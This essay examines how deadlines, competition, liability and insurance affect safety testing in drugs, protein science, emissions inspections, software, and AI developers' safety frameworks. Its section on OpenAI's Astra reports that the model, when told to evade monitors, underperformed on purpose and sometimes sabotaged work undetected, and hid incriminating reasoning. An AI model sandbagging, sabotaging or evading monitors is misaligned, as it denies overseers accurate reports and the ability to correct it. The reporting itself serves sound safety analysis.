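Evidence that AI companies rush their testing is mostly anecdotal. Other fields have better records, which researchers have used to measure how quality changed under deadlines or competition in drug approval, structural biology, vehicle inspection and software security.

### Drug reviews that finish just before a deadline

A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug in the United States. Since 1992, drug makers have paid the agency substantial fees, and in return it has agreed to work to deadlines. By 2008, it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

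Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. In the original study, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3% of other drugs.

The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings but said the agency's own records had left out many too. In his corrected figures for 1993 to 2005, reported in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of 88 drugs approved shortly before their deadlines had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others. The rate for near-deadline drugs was three times the rate for the others, down from almost five times before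 the corrections.

These percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few errors could change them considerably. If five of the 13 did not belong there, the near-deadline rate would fall from 15% to 9%.

A bigger weakness is that the drugs approved near the deadline may have been riskier to begin with. Reviewers can approve an obviously safe drug early, while one with worrying trial results is more likely to take until the last week. That could produce a gap even if haste did no harm. But the most difficult applications probably ran past the deadline, which would put them in the comparison group and make the gap smaller. Carpenter himself said that no single case showed that another two months of review would have made a difference.

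The FDA had no competitors and sold nothing, so this study is about deadlines rather than rivalry. If Carpenter and his colleagues are right, even a government tester can miss faults when it has promised to finish by a set date.

### Scientists who race to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by passing X-rays through protein crystals and fitting a model to the results. They deposit their models in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, whose software scores how well each model fits the data. The archive also records when a team collected its data and when it submitted its model. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to study the first released model of each of 20,434 proteins.

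The first scientists to publish a discovery get most of the credit for it. Hill and Stein could not observe how much each team feared a rival, so they estimated how important the team's protein had looked beforehand. They used facts such as the species the protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it to predict how often other scientists would cite the result. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

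Teams working on the important proteins had a roughly 10% chance of being in a race with another team, compared with 6% for teams working on less important ones. They finished about two and a half months sooner, and their models of the proteins scored 0.7 standard deviations lower for quality.

Important proteins might be harder to model, but adjusting for size, a good predictor of difficulty, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also compared other scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams have less reason to race, since they publish papers on only 19% of their models, compared with 83% for other scientists. The quality of their models also fell as proteins became more important, but less steeply. The difference between the two declines gives Hill and Stein's preferred estimate,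 that competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average model down to about the 34th percentile.

This estimate assumes that any hidden difficulty affected both kinds of team equally. A more direct comparison gives a weaker result. Teams that actually ended up in a race finished about five months sooner than others, but their models were of almost the same quality. Hill and Stein explain that they could identify only races in which the losing team had already submitted its model when the winner's came out. Scientists may also hurry because of rivals who turn out not to exist. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean the evidence on quality depends on indirect comparisons.

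A survey experiment by Hill and Stein supports the same conclusion. They described a project to scientists in several fields and randomly varied how much competition it seemed to face. Those who thought it was very competitive said they would work faster and carry out fewer quality checks. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual behavior, but the random variation rules out the possibility that competitive projects were just harder.

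Other teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. This was expensive, and it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Improving a model usually requires a new experiment, which typically costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, found that scientific teams that lost a race received less attention but were only 2.6% less likely to publish. People may therefore cut corners even when second place is worth a good deal, as it seems to be for the developers of open-weight models.

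### Garages that inspect their own customers' cars

New York State requires emissions tests and licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to carry them out. The state sets the price, so a garage can attract customers by passing their cars but not by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 inspection stations between 2007 and 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, and a station that lost them could also lose repair work worth far more than the inspection fee.

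Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles of each station. Each additional neighbour raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they allowed for the car's model, age, mileage and area. About 7% of cars failed, so with each extra rival, roughly one in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. Stations had 1.6 neighbours on average, so at 0.09 points each, competition would account for about 40,000 extra passes over the four years.

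The best evidence that stations were cheating comes from a difference in the rules for older and newer cars. A car's computer stores warnings about faults, which a mechanic can erase before the test. But erasing them also resets several indicators, some of which become ready again only after a long drive. Inspectors could accept two unready indicators on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on later models, so the trick was harder to use on the later ones. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. If areas with more rival stations had better-maintained cars, both groups should have passed more often there.

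New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. The new stations had few regular customers and could not offer an introductory discount because the price was fixed.

Still, Bennett and colleagues inferred the cheating from pass rates and did not observe it. At stations that test only their owner's vehicles, such as those of a police department, each extra neighbour lowered the pass rate by about 0.8 points. They take the lack of any increase in leniency at these stations as a sign that competition caused the increase elsewhere. But fear of losing customers cannot explain the drop, so crowded areas probably differ in some way the study did not capture.

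### Software makers that share a flaw

The best evidence in favour of competition comes from a study of security repairs. Programs from different companies often have the same security flaw, for instance because they contain the same borrowed code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, used these shared flaws to compare how quickly companies released a patch, a correction that customers can install. Companies were faster when another company had the same flaw, whether that company was a rival in the same market or sold a different kind of product.

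When companies share a flaw, customers can compare patch dates and easily see which companies were slow. Companies in other markets also had an effect, which suggests that rivalry wasn't the only cause. A flaw in many products gets more publicity, and one company's patch can show attackers what to look for in everyone else's software. The number of companies that share a flaw is therefore an imperfect measure of competition. Repair speed also doesn't measure how many flaws a product had when it was released.

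In *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, Jo (2017) found that web browser makers released patches faster when fewer companies dominated the market, which challenges the idea that more competitors lead to faster repairs. This benefit shrank when one company became too dominant, and for a given number of competitors, a more dominant company was slower to release patches. The study covered 586 browser flaws that companies found and patched between 2007 and 2016. Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from the traffic they send to search engines. A later version of the study, *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security* (Jo, 2024), appeared in the *Review of Network Economics*.

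Jo's theoretical model shows why more rivals might reduce security. There are *n* companies, and each earns an amount *a* per user. A share *B* of all users are loyal and never switch, while the rest divide themselves among the companies in proportion to each one's level of security, *s*. Reaching that level costs φ*s*²/2, so each improvement costs more than the one before. In equilibrium, every company chooses

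*s* = √[(*a*/φ)(1 − *B*)(*n* − 1)/*n*²].

A monopolist spends nothing on security, because its users can't switch to a competitor. The incentive to invest in security is strongest when two companies compete. With five companies, each chooses a level of security 20% lower than with two, and with ten the level is 40% lower, because an improvement wins each company a smaller part of the market. User loyalty also weakens the incentive. If half of the users would never switch, security is 29% lower than if all of them might.

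In this model, some competition is much better than none, but more competitors make each company less careful. The browser data fit that pattern, though they come from a single market in which four products had more than 80% of users. Companies may also have changed their repair methods over the ten years for reasons unrelated to market shares.

Jo's results do not necessarily contradict those of Arora and colleagues, whose data from 2000 to 2003 covered many kinds of software. A company may fix a flaw quickly when a particular rival has the same one, but invest less in security overall when it has many rivals.

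### Which conditions apply to AI

None of these estimates can tell us how much testing AI companies skip. But the differences between the four fields suggest when pressure is likely to lower quality:

| Field | What customers could see | Who chose the tester | Repair after release | Effect of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Little about rare side effects | The law gave the job to the FDA | New warnings or withdrawal, too late for some patients | More safety problems near deadlines |
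| Protein models | Quality scores, but credit went mainly to whoever was first | No outside tester before submission for most of the period | Usually a new experiment | Lower quality |
| Emissions tests | Whether the car passed | The car's owner | The pollution could not be undone | More lenient tests |
| Security flaws | Which companies had released a patch | Not applicable | One patch for every copy | Faster repairs when others shared the flaw, but slower ones in a crowded browser market |

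Customers of AI products can easily see some kinds of quality. An airline soon notices if its chatbot is slow or often quotes the wrong fare, and it can test a competing model on the same questions. It is much less likely to notice a dangerous answer that appears once in a million conversations. Customers may also like a fault, as users did when GPT-4o flattered them, or want something that harms other people, like a driver who hopes a polluting car will pass its emissions test. Making quality visible helps only if quality is rewarded. Anyone can now look up how well a protein model scores, but a scientist's career may depend more on publishing it first.

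AI developers largely choose their own evaluators, much as drivers choose the garage that tests their car. The comparison is too harsh on METR, which is unpaid and has openly criticised Anthropic. It would fit better if evaluators competed for paid work and developers could switch to a more lenient one. The difference between older and newer cars offers some hope, since competition had almost no effect where the test was harder to cheat. A government body would not need to please the customer, but the FDA's experience suggests that it would still face deadline pressure.

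Companies may release products sooner when faults are easy to fix later. *Sell First Fix Later* models a software company that can correct every copy of its product with one patch. The larger the market, the more customers share the cost of that patch, so the company has a reason to release a product with more faults and repair it later. Makers of physical goods have less reason to do this because they must repair each item separately. In the same model, however, a monopolist releases its product later and with fewer faults than would be best for everyone, so early release is not always bad for society.

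AI products are not always so easy to repair, because retraining can introduce new faults and people can keep using a faulty open-weight model.

Competition is therefore most likely to improve AI products where faults are easy to see and repair, as when a customer-service agent keeps losing bookings. It is more likely to weaken testing for rare failures and for harm to outsiders, which customers seldom notice or pay to prevent. A chatbot could become more reliable in everyday use while its developer spends less time looking for its most dangerous faults.

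## When customers, courts and insurers reward safety

A company that sells a faulty AI product can lose customers, lawsuits, insurance cover and part of its market value. If those losses were large and certain enough, the company would test thoroughly out of self-interest. Competition would then make it more careful, because rivals could take its customers after an accident.

### How safety can pay for itself

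Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out when this happens. In his model, one supplier trains an AI system, and several competing deployers, such as travel agencies, use it in their chatbots. The system lowers the agencies' running costs but also causes accidents, such as giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. After each accident, the agency loses some of its reputation or faces a penalty. The supplier does not bear these losses directly.

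The supplier first decides how much safety training to give the model. It then bargains with each deployer over a fee. A safer model saves the deployer more money, so the supplier can charge more for it. Next, each deployer decides how much safety training to add, using data from its own customers. Finally, the deployers compete for sales. Tsoy works backwards from the last stage because each choice depends on what the companies expect to happen later.

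Let *k* be the total safety data behind a deployer's chatbot, with the supplier's data counting for less because it is less relevant to that deployer's customers. Accidents add *b*/*k*^β to the cost of each sale, where *b* is the accident cost per sale with only the model's basic training and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If β is 0.5, four times as much data halves accidents. *A* is the profit the deployer loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit, and λ is the price of one more piece of data.

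One more piece of data therefore saves the deployer β*bA*/*k*^(1+β). It keeps adding data until that saving falls to λ, which happens at

*k* = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If β is 0.5 and a court doubles the penalty for every accident, *b* doubles and *k* rises by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 59%. The number of accidents that training can prevent falls by only 21%, because each additional piece of data helps less than the one before. The formula applies while deployers are adding data of their own. If the supplier has already used more data than the formula gives, deployers add none.

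The same formula shows what happens when harm does not come back to the company, because *b* includes only the costs that the deployer pays. With β at 0.5, and the full-cost case set to 100:

| Share of accident costs the deployer pays | Safety investment | Preventable accidents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Half | 63 | 126 |
| One-tenth | 22 | 215 |

The share could be low because customers never notice most accidents, because outsiders suffer them, or because the company cannot afford to pay. Delay has a similar effect. If a company discounts future costs at 20% a year, damages due in five years count today for only about 40% of their amount. That cuts safety investment in the formula by about 46%.

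### Who invests too little

Tsoy finds that competing deployers generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A travel agency with fewer accidents, for example, has lower costs and can win customers from other agencies. The agency gains from winning those customers, but the industry as a whole does not. If five deployers sell fairly similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's similarity scale from 0 to 1), they aim for 76% more safety investment than would maximise their joint profit. With two deployers, the figure is 21%.

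This is the best theoretical support for the view that competition rewards safety, but the industry's profit is a low standard. If customers' benefit from their purchases also counts, the five deployers should invest about 5% more than they do, and the two about 20% more. Neither figure includes the direct harm accidents do to customers.

Tsoy shows in an appendix that adding that harm can justify less safety, although it would usually seem to justify more. This can happen because safer products are cheaper to provide and sell in larger numbers, and each extra sale brings some accidents that no training can prevent.

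With more competitors, each deployer also invests less in absolute terms because it earns less from the market. In the same example, each deployer in a market of five aims for 22% less than each deployer in a market of two. Jo's model of browser security gave a similar result for different reasons.

The supplier may invest too little in safety training even to maximise the industry's own profit. The training helps every deployer, but the supplier receives only part of that benefit in fees. Suppose it gets half of the gain from each deal through a flat subscription, and needs four times as much data to double the training's effect. It will then collect only a quarter of the data that would maximise joint profit. Charging by use, as Anthropic mostly does, makes the shortfall worse. A fee on every request raises the deployer's cost per sale and drives away some of its customers, so the supplier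 cannot charge as much. With five deployers, the supplier would collect about a quarter less data than under a subscription.

While deployers are still adding data, they make up the shortfall, so products are no less safe. This wastes money, though, because five companies each pay for work that the supplier could have done once. In practice, deployers can correct some faults much more easily than others. An airline can teach a chatbot its baggage rules, but it could hardly stop a model from behaving better in tests than in use.

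Tsoy's results concern everyday errors, such as offensive replies and unqualified advice, and he explicitly excludes catastrophes. He also assumes that the deployers are alike and that adopting AI doesn't let one drive the others out of business. His model has no launch dates, so nobody gains by releasing early, whereas developers in the race models do. He sketches a version with several suppliers, in which competition lowers their fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. His finding that competition encourages safety therefore applies to deployers, and we can infer little from it about developers racing to launch first.

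### What customers reward

Businesses are the customers most likely to pay for reliability, because they use a product thousands of times and can count its mistakes. Klarna and Ford brought back experienced staff when AI did worse than they expected, which suggests that businesses may take work away from unreliable AI. But they gave the work to people rather than to a more careful AI developer, so these cases don't show that developers gain customers by testing longer.

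It is hard to tell from sales figures how much buyers value reliability. Open-weight models won business once they were good enough and much cheaper, but buyers may have chosen them for their ability, price or reliability. A fair test would follow customers choosing between two models with the same price and ability but different error rates. Such pairs are rare, partly because a model that guesses less often may also answer fewer questions, as Gemini 4 Argon does.

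Consumers have given companies less reason to be careful. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) reports that AI companion apps earned $150 million on mobile devices in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. During those three years, several families sued Character.AI, one of the best-known companion companies, over the deaths or injuries of their children. The publicity may have slowed its rivals' growth, but it did not stop people from buying companion apps.

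Customers can punish only the faults they notice. Someone who becomes dependent on a chatbot may be its most loyal user until the damage is obvious, and parents who would object may not know their child has an account. Even an angry customer can only leave, and the company then loses no more than that customer's future payments, however great the harm.

### What investors punish

A fall in a company's share price can cost its owners far more than lost sales. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after an advertisement showed Google's Bard chatbot giving a wrong answer about a space telescope. The mistake harmed almost nobody, but investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, which had just presented its own AI search engine.

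If that is right, Google's managers could have drawn opposite lessons from the episode, either to check their products more carefully or to catch up with Microsoft faster. It is also a single case, and share prices move for many reasons. To isolate the effect of AI accidents, researchers would have to compare how many companies' share prices moved after an accident with how they would normally have moved with the market. They would also have to separate dangerous faults from embarrassing ones.

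Investors also respond only to harm they expect the company to pay for. A cheap product that injures outsiders can raise the share price if the company faces no legal consequences. While OpenAI and Anthropic remain private, there is no daily share price to show how investors judge their mistakes. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so once a disaster is large enough to wipe out their investment, a larger one costs them nothing more.

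### What courts can make companies pay

In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. The decision makes it harder for deployers to deny responsibility for such errors, but few people will bring a case over a few hundred dollars. If one misled passenger in 100 brought a case and won the same amount, the airline would pay an average of about C$8 per mistake.

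Suits over deaths involve much larger sums. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, alleging that his intense relationships with its chatbots had led to his death. The case ended in a settlement, and many other families also sued (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). A settlement can be expensive for a company, but it doesn't establish what the law requires, so other developers learn less from it than from a judgment.

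The European Union is about to make some of these cases easier to win. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

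A person who cannot see how a model works would often have no hope of proving that it was defective or that the defect caused harm. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what is presumed is likely. A model's developer can be liable when the model is a component of someone else's product. A manufacturer remains responsible for faults introduced by updates it controls.

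Under the directive, a company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. The defence depends on the general state of knowledge rather than what the company knew, so a developer cannot protect itself by skipping a test that others know how to run. The directive therefore affects testing more directly than a simple increase in damages would.

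The directive still leaves out much of the harm AI can do. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It doesn't compensate a passenger who only loses money on a fare, or a business whose working database is deleted by an AI agent, though both may have claims under other laws. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Claims normally expire after ten years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear. No court has yet applied these rules to a chatbot, so their effect on release decisions can only be predicted.

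Moving liability from deployers to developers might change less than it seems to. In Tsoy's model, if the law only redistributes the existing costs of accidents, the supplier raises its fee to cover its share and safety investment stays the same. Adding new liability encourages safety investment by making accidents more expensive, but it also discourages investment by making the business less profitable, which leaves less to gain from improving it. Investment rises overall if training can prevent most of the accidents.

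### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

Character.AI, which investors had valued at more than $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. But the company's accounts suggest that it would have failed even without the lawsuits, so its bankruptcy is not proof that AI companies suffer for being unsafe.

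Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives the main figures that the outlet 404 Media found in the court papers. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, $10 million a month in 2025 and $56.1 million in the first eight months of 2026, or about $7 million a month. Salaries and benefits cost another $2.5 million a month in 2026. Total revenue never rose above $5.3 million a month. At 2026 costs, the company would have lost about $4.2 million even in its best month for revenue, before any legal fees.

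By August, Character.ai was actually losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Legal costs explain part of the difference, as do other expenses and revenue below its peak. Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company considered its business unsustainable even apart from its legal problems.

The lawsuits may have hurt Character.AI beyond the legal bills by making investors less willing to rescue a company that faced an unknown number of claims over children's deaths. However, the company would probably have run out of money even with a perfectly safe product. Larger AI companies also spend heavily, but they can raise new money or draw on advertising profits, so a richer company with the same safety record might have survived.

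The bankruptcy also shows that a company may have little money left when claims against it arrive. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs as the buyer for the platform, with a bid of over $32 million. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company holds. Both deals need the court's approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

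According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company wants to sell its assets free of existing claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The buyer could then keep running the chatbots without paying for past harm, and people with claims against the old company would have to share the sale proceeds with its other creditors. The sale does give children some protection, because the accounts and data of users under 18 would not pass to the buyer.

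The cost also doesn't necessarily reach the people who made the decisions. Harrison Dupré reports that the founders returned to Google in September 2024 under a $2.7 billion deal, a few weeks before Garcia sued. Garcia also named the founders and Google as defendants, so she had someone with money to sue. A victim of a company without such wealthy connections might have had only the company to sue.

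### When insurance makes companies more careful

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a company has $50 million in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $500,000. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $5 million a year but save the company only $250,000. If the precaution cost $1 million a year, the company would do better without it.

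If the company had to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $10 million a year before the insurer's own costs. Halving the risk would reduce the premium to $5 million, so the company would now be willing to spend $1 million on the precaution. But the company would get the lower premium only if the insurer could tell that it had taken the precaution.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. An insurer can leave part of each loss with the company, charge more for risky behaviour, inspect the company, make safety measures a condition of cover or refuse to pay when the company breaks the conditions. It can also pay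 for safety research that no single customer would fund.

Insurers have often failed to reward safety. Trout cites cases in which they set premiums too low to win market share, encouraged customers to treat safety as a box-ticking exercise or helped them hide information. An insurer that demands a month of expensive tests may lose customers to one that asks only for a questionnaire, much as strict garages lost drivers to lenient ones.

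Commercial insurers have so far responded to AI partly by withdrawing coverage. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion makes a wealthy company more careful because it has to pay for its own accidents. A company without much money may carry on uninsured, which leaves its victims worse off.

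Other insurers have begun to sell policies made for AI. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched one that covers losses when a chatbot performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Such a policy rewards testing, because someone has to measure the chatbot's performance before it can be insured. These policies work best for frequent, visible errors, because insurers can use thousands of wrong answers about fares to set a price but have no similar record of AI catastrophes.

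This is unfortunate, because Trout thinks insurance could do the most good against catastrophes that harm people other than customers. He argues that insurers have less to add for small accidents involving a company's own product, because the risk of losing customers already gives the company a reason to take care. His argument therefore covers much of the danger that Tsoy's model leaves out.

Companies are unlikely to buy such cover voluntarily, since the company in the example would have to pay $10 million a year to avoid an expected loss of $500,000. Trout proposes that governments require the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably with a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. This insurer could insist on strict conditions because no competitor could undercut it. Each developer would also have a reason to object to the others' shortcuts,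 because it would help to pay for their accidents.

Such a requirement would be expensive, and some companies might not be able to afford the premium. If the insurer's estimate of the risk is right, those companies could operate only because other people bear that risk. But the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, and an insurer owned by developers might favor a low one. Trout would also forbid a developer from meeting the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, since the developer would still be paying for its own accidents. He works for an AI insurance company, which could benefit from a mandate, although it did not fund his paper.

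## Company safety promises, joint agreements and law

In a frontier safety framework, a company decides in advance which test results should stop a launch, so that managers don't have to decide in the week a rival releases a better product. The framework works only if the company follows it even when that is expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written frameworks in which some promises depend on what competitors do.

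### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company presents the revision as a tightening, with stronger requirements for what counts as sufficiently reducing a risk. But the revision also lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities but no comparable safeguards.

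OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions on the permission. The company must first confirm that the rival has done this. It must also judge that loosening would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must stay stronger than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

There is a reasonable argument for the clause. If a rival published an open-weight model that would tell anyone how to make a dangerous virus, an attacker would use that model, and OpenAI's filters on the subject would mostly hinder biology students. But a company that only has to stay stricter than a careless competitor can still lower its standards a long way. If every developer adopted the clause, one careless company could lead all of them to lower their standards towards its own. OpenAI also decides for itself whether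 it has met the conditions.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version clearly better than the old one, partly because it covers misaligned models that the company uses internally. But it says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI rarely specifies how sure it must be that a safeguard works.

Anthropic went further than OpenAI by dropping its commitment to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with a model's abilities. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. From October 2024, earlier versions also had an exception much like OpenAI's, under which Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection.

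Anthropic argues that safety is a collective-action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that stopped can no longer study the most advanced models or influence how others handle them. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that month that stopping alone would not have helped anyone if competitors were racing ahead.

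Anthropic replaced the old promise with a commitment to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Appendix A of version 3.4 of the policy sets out the commitments that depend on competitors.

A company's promise to delay when it is ahead applies when a delay would hurt it least, because with a long lead it can stop for a month and still be first. The promise does little when two companies are level, which is when they are most tempted to cut testing. If Anthropic and OpenAI each made this promise and each thought the other was ahead, neither would have to stop.

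Chris Painter of METR told Time that he understood the reasons for the change but worried that danger could now build up gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down a little too, which is some reason to think a lone slowdown isn't useless. That result depends on his assumptions.

In Anthropic's defence, a promise the company would break under pressure is worth little, and other developers may have planned around it. The new policy also requires the company to publish regular risk reports on its models. Anthropic (2026) describes several later revisions. In April, the company clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, although any company can do that without a policy. The same month, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose its board, the power to request external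 reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### How companies disclose their revisions

A company can weaken a safety commitment without making its products less safe. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, then extended the time between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. Other changes are harder to judge. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. The company called the revision minor, and the timing alone does not show that the launch caused it.

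*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 individual commitments through successive public versions of 12 developers' frameworks. A change counted as material if it altered, for instance, what the company would test, when it would test or how it would respond to the result. About 75% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment.

Zhu then checked whether readers could learn from a company's own account of a revision alone that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of material changes, they could not. Companies left out 30% of material changes entirely, and for another 34% they mentioned the commitment or its general type without explaining what had happened to it. They failed to clearly disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

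Companies differ widely in how they document changes to their safety policies. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Anthropic now usually publishes a copy with every change marked. Its version history lists no such copy for version 3.0, the rewrite that removed the commitment to pause, but the company did publish its reasons for that rewrite. The change log in a separate document that Anthropic wrote for regulators describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers cannot check the log against them.

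The percentages are less reliable than they look, because an AI model from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding. Zhu individually reviewed 244 of the 710 entries and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45. Three further runs with the same model gave similar results, but a model can repeat the same mistake, and no other person coded the data independently. The rules also counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one way and looser in another. However, most of Zhu's corrections to the disclosure codes made companies look more open, which is evidence against a bias towards the paper's thesis.

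Even a perfect count of the changes would not show that competition caused them. A developer might drop a test because it no longer measures anything useful or because a rival has launched without it, and the deletion would look the same in the text either way.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

The best evidence that a framework can slow a developer down is OpenAI's response to Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that Astra might have reached the framework's Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

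It had already stopped some training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an incident in which Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) together give this picture of what stopped:

| Work | How long it stopped |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
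| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Astra and hacking-related work in less secure environments | Until OpenAI had secured each task, with many still waiting on 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental training | Still on hold on 1 September |

Smaller training runs and tests continued under tighter controls. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, such as running code. As with Anthropic's classifiers, simple detectors pass suspicious cases to checks that use more computing power. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the work. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's newest filters, which do a narrower job.

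OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were due to follow within days. OpenAI initially kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Everyone else got a model with stricter filters and a monitor that can halt its work. The company warned that the monitor could also halt some legitimate work.

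Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round its cybersecurity safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, because it has more control over the reasoning it writes out and is less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Still, the company released Astra, its most capable model, even though monitoring works less well on it than on its predecessor.

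OpenAI accepted this delay while Anthropic, its main rival, carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In its announcements, OpenAI justified releasing Astra by the strength of its safeguards and did not invoke the clause about rivals. If the release slipped by the full 27 days between the first announcement and the launch, and Astra raised revenue by 5%, the delay would have cost OpenAI about $185 million in sales at its November revenue rate. But OpenAI had not announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much time it lost.

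The pause also followed a public breach, which gave OpenAI other reasons to slow down. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already left. Competition for employees can therefore push a company towards caution, at least while its researchers are worried and have other offers. Freedman added that market pressure would partly determine how long such efforts last.

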